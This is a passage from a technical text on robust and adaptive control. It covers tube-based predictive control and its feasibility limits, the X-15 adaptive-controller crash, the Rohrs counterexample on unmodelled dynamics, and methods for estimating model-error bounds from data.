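The tube's guarantee holds only if the optimiser can always find a plan. This requires recursive feasibility, meaning that if a plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. To ensure this, the designer requires each nominal plan to end in a terminal set, where a simple control law keeps the nominal state within its limits. In the example, the whole interval |z| ≤ 0.8 can be the terminal set, because the law v = −0.7z halves the nominal state at each step and never needs an input larger than 0.56.

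Suppose the current plan has states z₀, …, z_N and inputs v₀, …, v_{N−1}. We can build the next plan from its remainder:

1. The controller applies u = v₀ − 0.7(x − z₀). The new error, x⁺ − z₁, equals 0.5(x − z₀) + w and is at most 0.2, so z₁ is a valid starting state for the next plan.
2. The remaining inputs v₁, …, v_{N−1} take the nominal state from z₁ to z_N within the tightened limits, exactly as before.
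3. Since z_N is in the terminal set, the extra input −0.7z_N is permitted and keeps the nominal state in that set.

This is a complete plan of N steps, and the same argument applies at the step after that. The optimiser may find a better plan, but this one is always available. The real state never exceeds 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and the real input never exceeds 0.86 + 0.14 = 1. The proof assumes nothing about w except its bound.

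With a suitable terminal cost, the optimal cost also falls at each step by at least the cost of the nominal step just taken. The nominal state therefore tends to zero, and the real state ends up within 0.2 of zero. This feedback cannot guarantee a tighter bound, because a constant disturbance of 0.1 can hold the error at 0.2.

### The method's limit and the problem's limit

With the gain −0.7, the tube's radius is twice the bound on the disturbance. At a bound of 0.5, the tube fills the whole permitted range and z = 0 is the only nominal state left. Above 0.5, the design has no solution. Other gains give different limits:

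| Feedback gain on the error | Tube radius for a bound of 0.1 | Limit on nominal state | Limit on nominal input | Largest bound the design allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| −1.0 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| −1.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| −1.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.29 |

Weak feedback lets errors accumulate, while very strong feedback overcorrects and uses up the actuator's range. A gain of −1.2 removes each error in one step, so the tube only needs to cover one step's disturbance.

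For larger plants, Raković and Mayne choose the feedback by optimisation so that the tube takes up as little of the permitted ranges as possible. The feedback need not be linear. In their two-state example, disturbances can change each state by up to 0.5 per step. The optimised tube takes up half the distance from the target to each state limit and 37 per cent of the input range.

In the one-state example, the gain −1.2 reaches a bound of 5/6, or about 0.83, and no controller of any kind can do better. To see why, let the disturbance reach a size d above 5/6. Whatever input the controller chooses, the disturbances +d and −d lead to states that are 2d apart, so at least one of them is a distance d or more from zero. Suppose it is on the positive side, and let the disturbance equal +d from then on. Even if the controller always responds with u = −1, the state grows at each step by at least

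0.2x − 1 + d ≥ 1.2d − 1 > 0.

For d = 0.85, the state exceeds its limit by the seventh step. The argument applies to nonlinear controllers and controllers with memory, whereas the frequency-domain limits in an earlier section apply only to linear controllers.

If the disturbance bound is 0.7, the −0.7 design fails because the method is conservative, and a different gain fixes the problem. If the bound is 0.9, no change of method will help, and the engineer needs a stronger actuator, smaller disturbances or a less unstable plant. Relaxing the state limit would not help, because the state would keep growing past any limit.

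*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) derives limits of this kind for linear plants with many states. Suppose the plant has a pattern of deviation that grows by a factor λ > 1 at each step. No policy can keep the state within its constraints if the disturbance can push along that pattern with more than 1/λ times the strength of the input. Very narrow state constraints can lower this threshold, but widening them cannot raise it above 1/λ. An attacker who injects false commands can therefore force the state outside its constraints without completely cancelling the real commands.

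For a stable plant, the state limits affect how large a disturbance can be tolerated. With x⁺ = 0.8x + u + w and |u| ≤ 1, the largest tolerable disturbance is 1.4 if the state limit is |x| ≤ 2, and 1.6 if it is |x| ≤ 3.

One of the paper's numerical examples has two unstable modes, with factors of 1.2 and −1.5, and an input between −0.5 and 1. The paper's formula shows that control is impossible if disturbances to each state can exceed 0.29. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller disturbances may also make control impossible. The input range here is not symmetric about zero, and comparing the full widths of the two ranges, as in the argument above, rules out disturbances above about 0.21.

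In their other example, a limited force has to keep a mass near a target, and the disturbance enters through the same channel as the force. If the disturbance is 11 per cent stronger than the actuator, no controller can guarantee that the mass will stay within its limits for even ten steps, wherever the mass starts. Trodden and colleagues find that the exact limit on the disturbance over unlimited time is slightly lower than their bound.

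### Errors that depend on the plan

Engineers often use w to represent model error as well as outside disturbances. Suppose the actuator in the example is 10 per cent stronger than modelled, so the real plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + 1.1u. The difference from the model is then w = 0.1u. Since |u| ≤ 1, the uniform bound |w| ≤ 0.1 is correct and the tube guarantee holds.

This error shrinks with the input, but the uniform bound treats it as outside noise that could reach full size at any moment. Holding the state near 1 takes an input of only about 0.2, which produces an error of about 0.02. With the same feedback gain, a planner that used |w| ≤ 0.1|u| could hold the nominal state at 0.955, whereas the uniform bound limits it to 0.8.

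A uniform bound can even make a solvable problem look impossible. Suppose the coefficient 1.2 may be wrong by any amount δ up to 0.9 in either direction. Over the permitted range of states, the error δx can then reach 0.9, and no controller could withstand outside noise larger than 5/6. Yet the control u = −1.2x gives x⁺ = δx, which shrinks the state by at least 10 per cent per step from any start between −5/6 and 5/6. This works because the error δx is zero when the state is zero, whereas outside noise can still push the state away from zero.

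The same problem arises when engineers deliberately simplify a model so that a computer can plan with it quickly. Köhler, Scholz and Zeilinger (2025), in *Robust reduced-order model predictive control using peak-to-peak analysis of filtered signals*, replace the uniform bound with one that depends on the planned inputs. Alongside the simplified model, the planner simulates one extra quantity δ, which in the absence of outside disturbances obeys

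dδ/dt = −λδ + γ|r|².

The signal r is a filtered version of the planned inputs and the simplified model's states. Solving a linear matrix inequality gives the constants λ and γ, and √(γλδ) is a guaranteed bound on the error in the predicted output. At each moment, the planner tightens the output limits by this bound and adds the bound to the cost function. Plans that excite the missing dynamics therefore have a higher cost function value and tighter output limits.

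Köhler and colleagues tested the scheme in simulation on a chain of 50 masses joined by springs and dampers, using an eight-state simplification of the full 100-state model. The controller pushes the last mass to bring the first mass to position 1, which is also the upper limit on the first mass's position. A planner that treated the eight-state model as exact exceeded the limit, while the robust planner brought the mass to the target without exceeding it.

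It could do so because the filter passes only fast changes, for which the simplified model is inaccurate. As the chain comes to rest, r and the error bound both tend to zero. A uniform bound would still allow for a large error at rest and keep the mass away from its target. Along the same planned path, the new bound was about 10,000 times smaller than the bounds from a uniform method and an earlier input-dependent one. Both of those bounds were larger than the permitted range. Computing the constants took 206 seconds on a laptop, and each plan took about 0.7 seconds.

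These results depend on favourable assumptions. The chain is stable without control, the planner knows its initial state exactly, and Köhler and colleagues chose the filter by hand. In the test, the planner computed a single plan for 300 seconds, though they outline the changes needed for repeated planning. Most importantly, they calculate the error bound by comparing the simplified model with a full model they assume is perfect. For a real structure, the guarantee would also need a prior bound on whatever the 100-state model leaves out.

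## Adaptive control and the failures caused by unmodeled dynamics

The controllers described so far rely on a bound on model error that the engineer sets in advance. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while the plant runs, so it can start with a poor model and still work well later. Engineers began using this idea in the 1950s for aircraft whose response to their control surfaces changes greatly with speed and altitude. An early adaptive controller contributed to a fatal crash in 1967, and in the 1980s researchers found that later ones, despite their stability proofs, could fail on almost any physical plant.

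### The X-15's gain changer

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that flew to the edge of space, where its control surfaces had almost no effect. As it descended into thicker air, their effect grew quickly, and a gain suited to high altitude became far too large. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the Honeywell MH-96, the controller that handled this change on 65 flights.

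The MH-96 passed the pilot's stick command through a simple model of the desired response, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. It multiplied the difference between this response and the measured rotation by a variable gain. A gain changer raised that gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, then held the oscillation below a preset size. The designers therefore did not need accurate aerodynamic data, but the loop had almost no gain margin when it worked as intended.

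Electrical noise or turbulence could also look like the start of an oscillation and cause the gain changer to lower the gain. A large command could saturate the electronics and mask a real oscillation, letting the gain rise above the stability limit. Because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, saturation in one axis could remove all control in the other. NASA reports that the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

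### The crash of 15 November 1967

Only the third X-15 carried the MH-96. Major Michael Adams was flying it when an electrical disturbance at about 85,000 feet degraded the controls. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, uses the radio transcript to reconstruct what happened next. Adams switched to backup systems and continued the climb. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre went too far, and the nose began to drift to the right. At the peak of 266,000 feet, it pointed 15° away from the direction of flight. The drift continued until the aircraft was flying sideways, and it entered a spin at about Mach 5.

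According to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*, Adams radioed that the aircraft "seems squirrelly" and then that it was in a spin. He recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was diving upside down at Mach 4.7. The MH-96 then began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of fixed size, which prevented further recovery. The forces reached 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways, and the aircraft broke up. Orr, Barshi and Statler (2015), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, write that the accelerations had incapacitated Adams, who died in the crash.

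The accident board concluded that Adams had probably misread a cockpit needle, mistaking a roll indication for sideslip, and might have had vertigo. The electrical fault had added to his workload. These findings explain the drift and the spin better than any fault in the adaptation. The controller contributed most clearly to the accident after the spin, when, according to NASA's report, saturation removed damping and effective control until the forces exceeded the strength of the airframe.

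Dydek and colleagues also simulated the flight, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces that controlled pitch and roll. The simulation reproduced the drift to about 15°, the dive with rapid rotation and the limit cycle, but not the excessive wing rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin. Because the size and location of the fault were assumed, the simulation shows a possible cause but does not establish it.

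With the same simulated fault, a modern adaptive controller completed the flight. Dydek and colleagues conclude that modern controllers would have flown all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safely. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because they tested the new controller on a loss of actuator effectiveness, the kind of fault they had designed it for. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious and examines how the controller and the aircraft "might have" interacted to cause the crash. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

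### Stability proofs and the order of the model

The MH-96 had no stability proof, and neither did the MIT rule, another method of the late 1950s. The MIT rule changes a gain in the direction that reduces the squared tracking error. If it adjusts one gain on the command so that the plant 1/(s + 1) follows a model with the same transfer function, the loop is stable for any constant command R and adaptation speed γ. If the plant has an extra lag of 0.1 seconds, the loop is stable only when γR² is below 11. With γ = 1, it is stable for a command of 3 but diverges for a command of 4, whereas the size of the command never affects stability in a linear loop with fixed gains.

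Model-reference adaptive control, for which researchers found general stability proofs around 1980, chooses the adjustment so that a Lyapunov function decreases. Take a plant dy/dt = −ay + bu, where the designer knows only that b is positive. The output should follow a reference model, dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r, where r is the command. The controller is u = gr − ky, and the tracking error e = y − y_m drives both gains:

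dg/dt = −γre,  dk/dt = γye.

Let g\* = 3/b and k\* = (3 − a)/b be the gains that would make the plant match the model exactly. Then

V = e²/2 + b[(g − g\*)² + (k − k\*)²]/(2γ)

satisfies dV/dt = −3e². The gains therefore stay bounded, and the error tends to zero for every bounded command. The proof needs no limit on the size of a or b, and the gains need not converge to g\* and k\*.

It does need the plant to have exactly this form. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) lists the corresponding assumptions for larger plants. The designer must know an upper limit on the number of poles and the exact difference between the numbers of poles and zeros. The proofs also generally assume stable zeros and a known sign for the plant's gain. With these assumptions, the designer can ensure that the transfer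 function from gain errors to tracking error never shifts the phase by more than 90°. Unmodeled dynamics add phase lag at high frequency, so no physical plant is certain to meet this condition.

### The Rohrs counterexample

Rohrs and colleagues, who included Michael Athans and Gunter Stein, applied the adaptive law above to the plant

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The designer assumes only that the plant is first-order, like the first factor, and leaves out the second factor, which is well damped and hardly affects slow signals. For the first factor alone, the ideal feedback gain is k = 1. The full plant's phase reaches −180° at 16.1 radians per second, and the loop is stable for constant k up to 17, so a fixed controller with k = 1 would have a large gain margin.

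The adaptive loop can become unstable in two ways. Both arise because the adaptive law multiplies the error by another signal and integrates the product. If the two signals contain sine waves of the same frequency, their product can have a nonzero average, which makes the integral grow steadily.

In the first route, the command contains a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second. At the starting gains, the component in phase with that wave is 0.034 times the command in the model's output and −0.070 times the command in the plant's. The plant's output is too low, so the law raises g. This would help if the plant were first-order, but here it makes the output more negative and the error larger. In the simulation, the gains and the output rose steadily until the loop became unstable, at gains that would have been safe if held constant.

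The second route needs only a disturbance. Suppose the command is zero and the sensor reads 3 too high. The measured output settles at 3/(1 + 2k), which is never zero. Since e = y when the command is zero, the law becomes

dk/dt = 9/(1 + 2k)².

The gain k can only rise, and it passes 17 after about 13 minutes. This rise can destabilize the loop because of the neglected factor; if the plant were first-order, the loop would remain stable at any gain.

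The simulations by Rohrs and colleagues confirm both routes:

| Command | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within 80 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | unstable within 10 minutes |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | unstable within 20 minutes |

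The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output. If the disturbance in the fourth row were ten times smaller, the loop would run for about 16 hours before failing. A short test would not reveal the problem, because the output looks almost steady while the gain drifts.

An earlier version of the paper (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. Two researchers had found errors in the original simulations, but the corrected simulations still became unstable. The 1985 version accepted adaptive control where engineers could add "safety nets", such as a backup controller known to be stable.

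### Too little information in the signals

Karl Johan Åström's commentary, which the journal printed after the 1985 paper, gives a different explanation. A constant command provides enough information to determine only one number, but the controller adjusts two. In the example, any pair of gains with 2g = 1 + 2k gives the right steady output, so a disturbance can push the gains along that line without causing much tracking error.

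A sinusoidal command determines both gains. It must be low enough in frequency for the model to be accurate and strong enough to outweigh high-frequency inputs and noise. Engineers call a signal persistently exciting if it keeps supplying enough information to determine all the adjustable gains. Åström recommends monitoring the excitation and, when it is too weak, either adding a test signal or switching off the adaptation. He compares this to the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data."

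Brian Anderson argued in 1982 that sufficient excitation makes the ideal adaptive loop exponentially stable, so it can tolerate some model error and disturbance. Rohrs and colleagues accept this but warn that the tolerated amounts may be extremely small. Anderson also studied bursting, in which an adaptive loop runs quietly for a long time, oscillates violently and then settles again. While the loop is quiet, the gains drift for lack of information. Once they cross the stability limit, the loop oscillates, and the oscillation supplies excitation that can bring the gains back until the next burst.

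Georgiou and Smith later extended the gap metric to nonlinear loops and showed that a standard adaptive law can have a robustness margin of zero. For the plant 1/(s − 1), the law u = −ky with dk/dt = y² stabilises the loop from any starting point. Multiplying the plant by (50 − s)/(50 + s) delays fast signals without changing their size. The ν-gap between the two plants is below 0.04, but a constant gain stabilises the new plant only if it is between 1 and 49. If y starts at 100, k passes 49 in about 5 milliseconds, and the loop diverges because k can never decrease. Replacing 50 with a larger number can make the change in the plant arbitrarily small, but a large enough starting value of y still causes divergence. By contrast, a constant gain of 2.41 stabilises every plant within a ν-gap of 0.38 of the original.

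### Repairs and the knowledge they need

Engineers have several ways to stop the gains from drifting, and the Rohrs plant with zero command and a constant sensor error shows how they work.

A dead zone stops adaptation when the measured error is below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a sensor error of 3 raises k only to 2.5, which is safe, but a sensor error of 30 raises it to 29.5, far above the limit of 17. A sensor error of 3 also raises k to 29.5 if the threshold is 0.05. The designer must therefore know roughly how large the disturbances are and set the threshold high enough for them.

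Leakage continually pulls the gain back towards a chosen value, usually zero. With dk/dt = y² − 0.1k, the sensor error of 3 again leaves k at 2.5, while an error of 30 leaves it at about 12.8. But the gain also decays when there is no disturbance, so the output no longer follows the model exactly. If the plant is unstable, leakage can reduce the gain below the level needed for stability.

In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, Nguyen calculates how strong a related correction must be. As adaptation becomes very fast, the corrected controller approaches a linear one with feedback gain 2/ν, where ν sets the strength of the correction. The Rohrs plant has a gain limit of 17, so ν must be above 0.117. Nguyen chooses 0.426 for a phase margin of 45°. But this calculation uses the unmodeled factor, which the designer in the example does not know about.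 For plants that uncertainty could make unstable, Nguyen's general theorem also requires a prior bound on the unknown coefficients, because too strong a correction can cause instability.

In another of Nguyen's examples, a first-order plant with very fast adaptation, a delay of 0.002 seconds destabilises the standard law. The corrected law tolerates a delay of 0.28 seconds, but the plant's output settles at 1.5 instead of 1.

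Projection keeps the gains inside a set that the designer chooses in advance. Limiting k to between 0 and 10 would keep it from slowly drifting to 17. The designer must know that the set contains suitable gains and excludes dangerous ones, which again requires information about the unmodeled dynamics. Even then, the loop can become unstable if the gains change quickly within the set.

### L1 adaptive control

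L1 adaptive control, which Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan introduced in the 2000s, estimates the unknown effects quickly but low-pass filters the resulting correction before it reaches the actuator. The filter is meant to keep fast adaptation from exciting the unmodeled dynamics. The standard theorem requires bounds on the unknown coefficients and a filter that satisfies a small-gain condition based on those bounds. Researchers have flown L1 controllers on a subscale jet transport at NASA and on a piloted Learjet.

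Critics, including Romeo Ortega and Elena Panteley, questioned how much of this performance comes from adaptation. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = −ax + u + σ, where σ contains everything unknown, and the controller has to bring x to zero. With very fast estimation, the controller can calculate σ from the measured motion. If the filter is ω/(s + ω), the resulting control is

u = −ωx − ωa∫x dt.

This is an ordinary proportional-integral controller with fixed gains. The flight tests are good evidence that the design works on those aircraft, but they do not show that it works because it adapts. The calculation also shows that the filter's bandwidth ω is the feedback gain, so the designer must keep it low enough that the unmodeled dynamics do not destabilize the loop.

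### Recent theorems

Since 2023, Iasson Karafyllis and Miroslav Krstić have developed deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression, which needs no prior bound on the disturbance or on the unknown coefficients. The designer chooses how much error to accept, and the controller raises its gain only while the error is larger than that. For the first-order part of the Rohrs plant, with a sensor error d and an accepted error ε, the gain settles at (d/ε − 1)/2. This is finite for every d, so the method prevents endless drift even if the designer doesn't know d. When the neglected factor is included, however, the gain stays below 17 only if d is less than 35 times ε, so this example still requires a bound on unmodeled dynamics.

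*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, October 2026) proves a theorem that covers a broad class of nonlinear models, including many neural networks. At each step, the controller finds the parameters that best fit all past data and chooses its input as if they were correct. The theorem requires a known, bounded set that contains the true parameters, a model that the controller can invert to find the right input, and a nonlinear counterpart of the minimum-phase condition. It does not require persistent excitation, and the estimates need not converge to the true values.

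Li then adds an unmodeled term whose size is at most δ times one plus the combined size of the recent inputs and outputs. If δ is below a threshold δ₀, the average squared input and output stay bounded, and the average squared tracking error exceeds the noise level by at most a constant times δ^(4/(d + 2)), where d is the number of parameters. For δ = 0.01, this factor is 0.01 with two parameters but 0.83 with 98, so the bound may be of little use for judging the accuracy of a model with many parameters. The theorem gives no guarantee above δ₀, which depends on properties of the plant and the noise.

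A larger neural network may leave a smaller unmodeled term, but Li notes that it can also lower the threshold and leaves the size of this trade-off to future research.

Fitting past data perfectly is not enough to ensure stability either. Li constructs a noise-free feedback loop in which the estimates may take any value. Every estimate fits all past measurements exactly, yet the output doubles at each step. Each new estimate is wrong at the plant's current output, a value the plant has never reached before.

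## Estimating the bound on model error from data

Robust control and most repairs to adaptive control need a bound on model error before the design starts. Part of the bound comes from physics. For example, a computer that reads its sensor every 10 milliseconds can add up to 10 milliseconds of delay. Another part comes from component tolerances. If a supplier guarantees an actuator's gain to within 5 per cent and a sensor's to within 2 per cent, the loop gain can be at most 7.1 per cent too high. Engineers also test the finished plant and use judgement for effects that nobody has listed or measured.

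Smith and Doyle wrote in *Model Validation* (1992) that no theory existed for choosing these bounds systematically. *Quadric Inclusion Programs* (2018) warns that if the uncertainty set is not believable, H-infinity synthesis provides guesses instead of guarantees, and the size of the set becomes another parameter to tune. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compute the bound from measurements.

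### Set-membership identification

Set-membership identification keeps every model that could have produced the data. *Fundamental limitations and Capabilities of Robust Identification and Adaptive Control* (Dahleh and Tsitsiklis, 1995) describes it for a linear plant with a known input and a measured output. The engineer assumes that the plant belongs to a certain class of models and that the disturbance in the output never exceeds a limit δ. The uncertainty set contains every model in the class whose output, combined with some disturbance within that limit, equals the measured output. New measurements can only remove models from the set.

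Suppose the plant is a single unknown gain, and two tests with an input of 1 give outputs of 2.05 and 1.90. The set depends heavily on δ:

| Assumed limit δ | Gains that fit both tests |
| --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 1.85 to 2.10 |
| 0.10 | 1.95 to 2.00 |
| 0.08 | 1.97 to 1.98 |
| 0.05 | none |

Assuming a lower limit on the disturbance makes the estimate of the gain look more precise. If the limit is so low that no gain fits the data, the engineer knows it is wrong. If the true gain is 1.90, the disturbance in the first test was 0.15, so a limit of 0.08 is also wrong. But some gains still fit the data under that limit, so the engineer cannot tell from the data that the set excludes the true gain.

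In *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy*, Lauricella and Fagiano (2020) estimate the noise limit and the plant's decay rate from data, then use both to define the set of possible models and to bound simulation errors over an infinite horizon. But a future disturbance may be larger than any in a finite record, so anyone who uses such an estimate assumes that the record is representative.

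More data shrink the set of possible models only up to a point. Dahleh and Tsitsiklis measure the set by its diameter, the largest distance between two models in it. Even with the best input and an arbitrarily long experiment, the diameter is either 2δ or infinite, depending on the class of models. For plants whose impulse response has a known finite length, the diameter can be reduced to 2δ, but the required length of the experiment grows exponentially with the length of the response, even if the engineer accepts an error several times larger than δ. Dahleh and Tsitsiklis conclude that the usual worst-case assumptions are too conservative to be practical and need some probabilistic elements. *Model validation for control and controller validation in a prediction error identification* (Gevers, Bombois and colleagues, 2002) similarly criticizes worst-case methods because they do not average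 out the noise and their prior assumptions are hard to check.

According to *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (2026), earlier experiment designs had proofs of accuracy after a finite experiment only for plants with finite impulse responses.

### The unseen tail

A linear plant's impulse response is its output h₀, h₁, h₂, … after a single unit pulse. It determines the plant's response to any input, but every test ends before the response has died away completely.

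Worst-case H-infinity identification bounds the H-infinity norm of the error that remains after such tests. In the version by Helmicki, Jacobson and Nett (1991), in *Control oriented system identification*, the engineer applies sine waves to measure points on the frequency response, then computes a transfer function from these noisy points. The method needs three prior bounds: a minimum relative stability, which concerns how quickly the response dies away, a maximum for a certain gain, and a maximum noise level. The first two imply that

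|h_k| ≤ M rᵏ, for some known M and some known r below 1.

Suppose the engineer knows the first 50 samples, h₀ to h₄₉, exactly. The remaining samples can change the transfer function at any frequency by at most

Σ M rᵏ = M r⁵⁰/(1 − r), summing from k = 50 to infinity.

With M = 1, the bound is about 0.05 for r = 0.9 and about 60 for r = 0.99. Both cases use the same 50 measurements, so the whole difference comes from the assumed decay rate. The bound is exact, because a plant whose unseen samples equal rᵏ reaches it when the input is constant.

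If the samples are 0.1 seconds apart, r = 0.9 corresponds to a slowest time constant of about 1 second and r = 0.99 to one of about 10 seconds. An engineer may have good physical reasons to rule out the slower response. Otherwise, the test has to last longer, because with r = 0.99 it takes about 760 samples to reduce the bound on the tail to 0.05.

A decay rate estimated from the record can miss a slow component of the plant's response. Suppose the 50 samples follow 0.9ᵏ closely, with measurement noise of up to 0.001. The plant could also have a component 0.001 × 0.9999ᵏ, with a time constant of about 17 minutes, perhaps because the equipment gradually warms up. The noise would hide this component, but the component would double the plant's gain for constant inputs, from 10 to 20.

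Data can show that an assumed decay rate is too fast. With M = 1 and r = 0.9, the sample h₄₀ cannot exceed 0.015, so a measured value of 0.2 with small noise would refute the assumption. *Worst case system identification in H∞* (Chen, Nett and Fan, 1995) develops a test of this kind for the prior bounds of H-infinity identification. Passing the test gives some confidence that the bounds are "not invalid".

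A short data record can be enough to design a useful controller. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Robust Control from Coarse-Grained Identification* (2017) describes controllers designed from simulated impulse responses cut off after 10 to 70 samples. With 30 samples, the model's relative error varied between 15 and 30 per cent, but many controllers followed their commands reasonably well.

### Refuting a bound

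Model validation tests a complete uncertain model against an experiment. Smith and Doyle ask whether any combination of a disturbance and a model error, each within its assumed limit, would reproduce the measured output exactly. They show that this calculation closely resembles the one for μ, and for many models it becomes a quadratic optimisation problem. The test needs no assumptions about the physical plant, because the assumed limits apply only to the model. They use frequency-domain measurements, while *A time-domain approach to model validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) uses the recorded signals directly.

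If no combination fits, the model is wrong, but even if one does, another experiment may still refute the model. Smith and Doyle call "validation" a misleading term because it is "never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it." Gevers and colleagues point out that almost any model would pass an experiment with little data and a very small input.

Consider the model y = (1 + δ)u + n, where the gain error δ is at most 0.2 and the noise n is at most 0.05. An input of 1 can produce an output of at most 1.25, so a measured output of 1.3 refutes the model. The engineer can repair it by raising the limit on δ to 0.25 or the limit on n to 0.1, and the measurement fits both repairs equally well.

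A gain error can destabilise a linear loop but outside noise cannot, so an engineer who attributes every discrepancy to noise will underestimate the danger of instability. Further experiments can help separate the two causes. If the whole deviation of 0.3 came from a gain error, an input of 10 would produce an output of 13. If it came from noise that never exceeds 0.3, the output would lie between 9.7 and 10.3.

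The same test can detect faults during operation. A gradual increase in the model error needed to explain the data may indicate wear, and a sudden jump may indicate a failure.

### Modelling the error

A model can pass the usual statistical tests and still be a poor basis for control design. Ljung, in *Identification, Model Validation and Control*, simulates the plant 1/((s + 1)(0.05s + 1)) and samples it every 5 milliseconds. A first-order model fits the output well and passes the tests, but a high-gain controller designed from it for a bandwidth of 10 hertz makes the real loop unstable. The cause is a short lag that the model leaves out, as with the earlier plants P₁ and P₂.

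Ljung's remedy is to fit a second model, called the model error model. The engineer subtracts the first model's prediction from the measured output and fits a flexible, high-order model from the input to the remainder. This gives an estimate of the first model's error at each frequency, with a confidence band around it. If the band contains zero at every frequency, the data do not contradict the first model. The band's outer edge also shows how much error a controller should tolerate, so it can guide the choice of the weight W.

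The width of the band depends on the experiment. For a model of order n and N samples, the variance of the estimated transfer function at each frequency is approximately

(n/N) × (noise power)/(input power).

The standard deviation is 0.003 when n = 10, N = 10,000 and the noise power is 1 per cent of the input power. It rises to 0.3 at a frequency where the input has 10,000 times less power. Ljung says the data provide no information about the plant outside the frequencies that the input excites.

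The variance also leaves out part of the error. Ljung's more general bound has a term for correlation between the input and the disturbance, which is small only if the two are independent. Another term covers the tail of the impulse response, so this method also needs a prior assumption about its decay.

The confidence band is reliable only if the flexible model can represent the real error. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) warns that when errors in the model's form are larger than the noise, calculated bounds understate how much the estimates vary. It recommends repeating the fit with different inputs and comparing the actual spread of the estimates with the calculated one.

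Gevers and colleagues fit a full-order model to the plant instead of to the error. If the model has the right form, this gives an ellipsoid of possible coefficients that contains the true ones with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. They then derive an exact test of whether a given controller stabilises every model in this set. They measure the set by the largest ν-gap between the nominal model and any other member, since a smaller gap guarantees stability with a larger class of controllers.

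### Accuracy where the loop needs it

Identification for control is meant to make the model accurate at the frequencies that matter most to the intended loop, which usually lie near its bandwidth. Suppose the plant's gain is 50 per cent higher than modelled. Where the loop gain L is 100, this changes the complementary sensitivity T by only 0.003, because feedback suppresses the error. Where L is 0.01, T changes by 0.005, because feedback has little effect there. But where L has magnitude 1 and a phase lag of 120°, T changes by 0.38.

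Ljung shows that if the total input power is limited, the best open-loop experiment distributes it across frequencies in proportion to the square root of the product of the noise power and the importance of accuracy at each frequency. That importance depends on the unknown plant, so engineers often repeat a cycle of fitting a simple model, designing a controller, running the loop and using the new data to improve the model. Ljung warns that unless the model is already good, this cycle may settle on one that is not the best for control.

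The results of tests under feedback also depend on the controller used. *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that validation with closed-loop data looks for the model that best predicts the loop with the controller that was running, so a model that passes may predict poorly with another controller.

### What feedback hides

Running feedback can even make the plant impossible to identify. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = Ax + Bu and the controller always applies u = Kx. Then, for any matrix E of the right size,

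A + BK = (A − EK) + (B + E)K.

The plants (A, B) and (A − EK, B + E) therefore produce the same data under this controller. Neither a longer record nor random disturbances to the state help distinguish them, because u remains an exact multiple of x.

Under the feedback u = −0.7x, the state of the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u from the section on predictive control halves at each step. With E = −1.5, the alternative model is x⁺ = 0.15x − 0.5u, which also halves the state under this feedback. But this model is stable without feedback, and its actuator pushes in the opposite direction. An engineer who trusted this model might switch the feedback off, and deviations in the real plant would then grow by 20 per cent per step.

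In *Reticulating Splines*, Recht (2026) applies this argument to robots, whose low-level controllers always run to protect the machine and the people around it. He concludes that the parameters of closed-loop systems cannot be identified, so engineers who build simulators have to guess them. This is true when the controller is fixed and there is no other input. In the example, however, running the plant with a second gain, −0.9, would multiply the state by 0.3 at each step. Combining this with the result from the first gain gives A = 1.2 and B = 1.

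Another solution is to add an independent test signal to the control, but feedback reduces this signal to a fraction S of its size at the plant's input. In the car loop at low frequency, S is one twentieth, so the useful input power falls by a factor of 400. By Ljung's variance formula, the engineer then needs 400 times as many samples to match the accuracy of an open-loop test with the same signal.

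### Probabilities in place of certain bounds

Probabilistic methods accept a small chance that the plant lies outside the set. In the scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed for control in the 2000s, a computer draws random plants from an assumed distribution and the engineer requires the controller to work for all of them. If a controller fails on more than 1 per cent of plants, the chance that it passes 459 independent random tests is below 1 per cent. If a convex optimisation uses the samples to choose 10 numbers in the controller, the same assurance requires about 1,900 samples.

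The method allows plants of any complexity, but its guarantee, like any probabilistic guarantee, depends on the assumed distribution. Recht asks what the right distribution would be for the friction coefficient of a surface.

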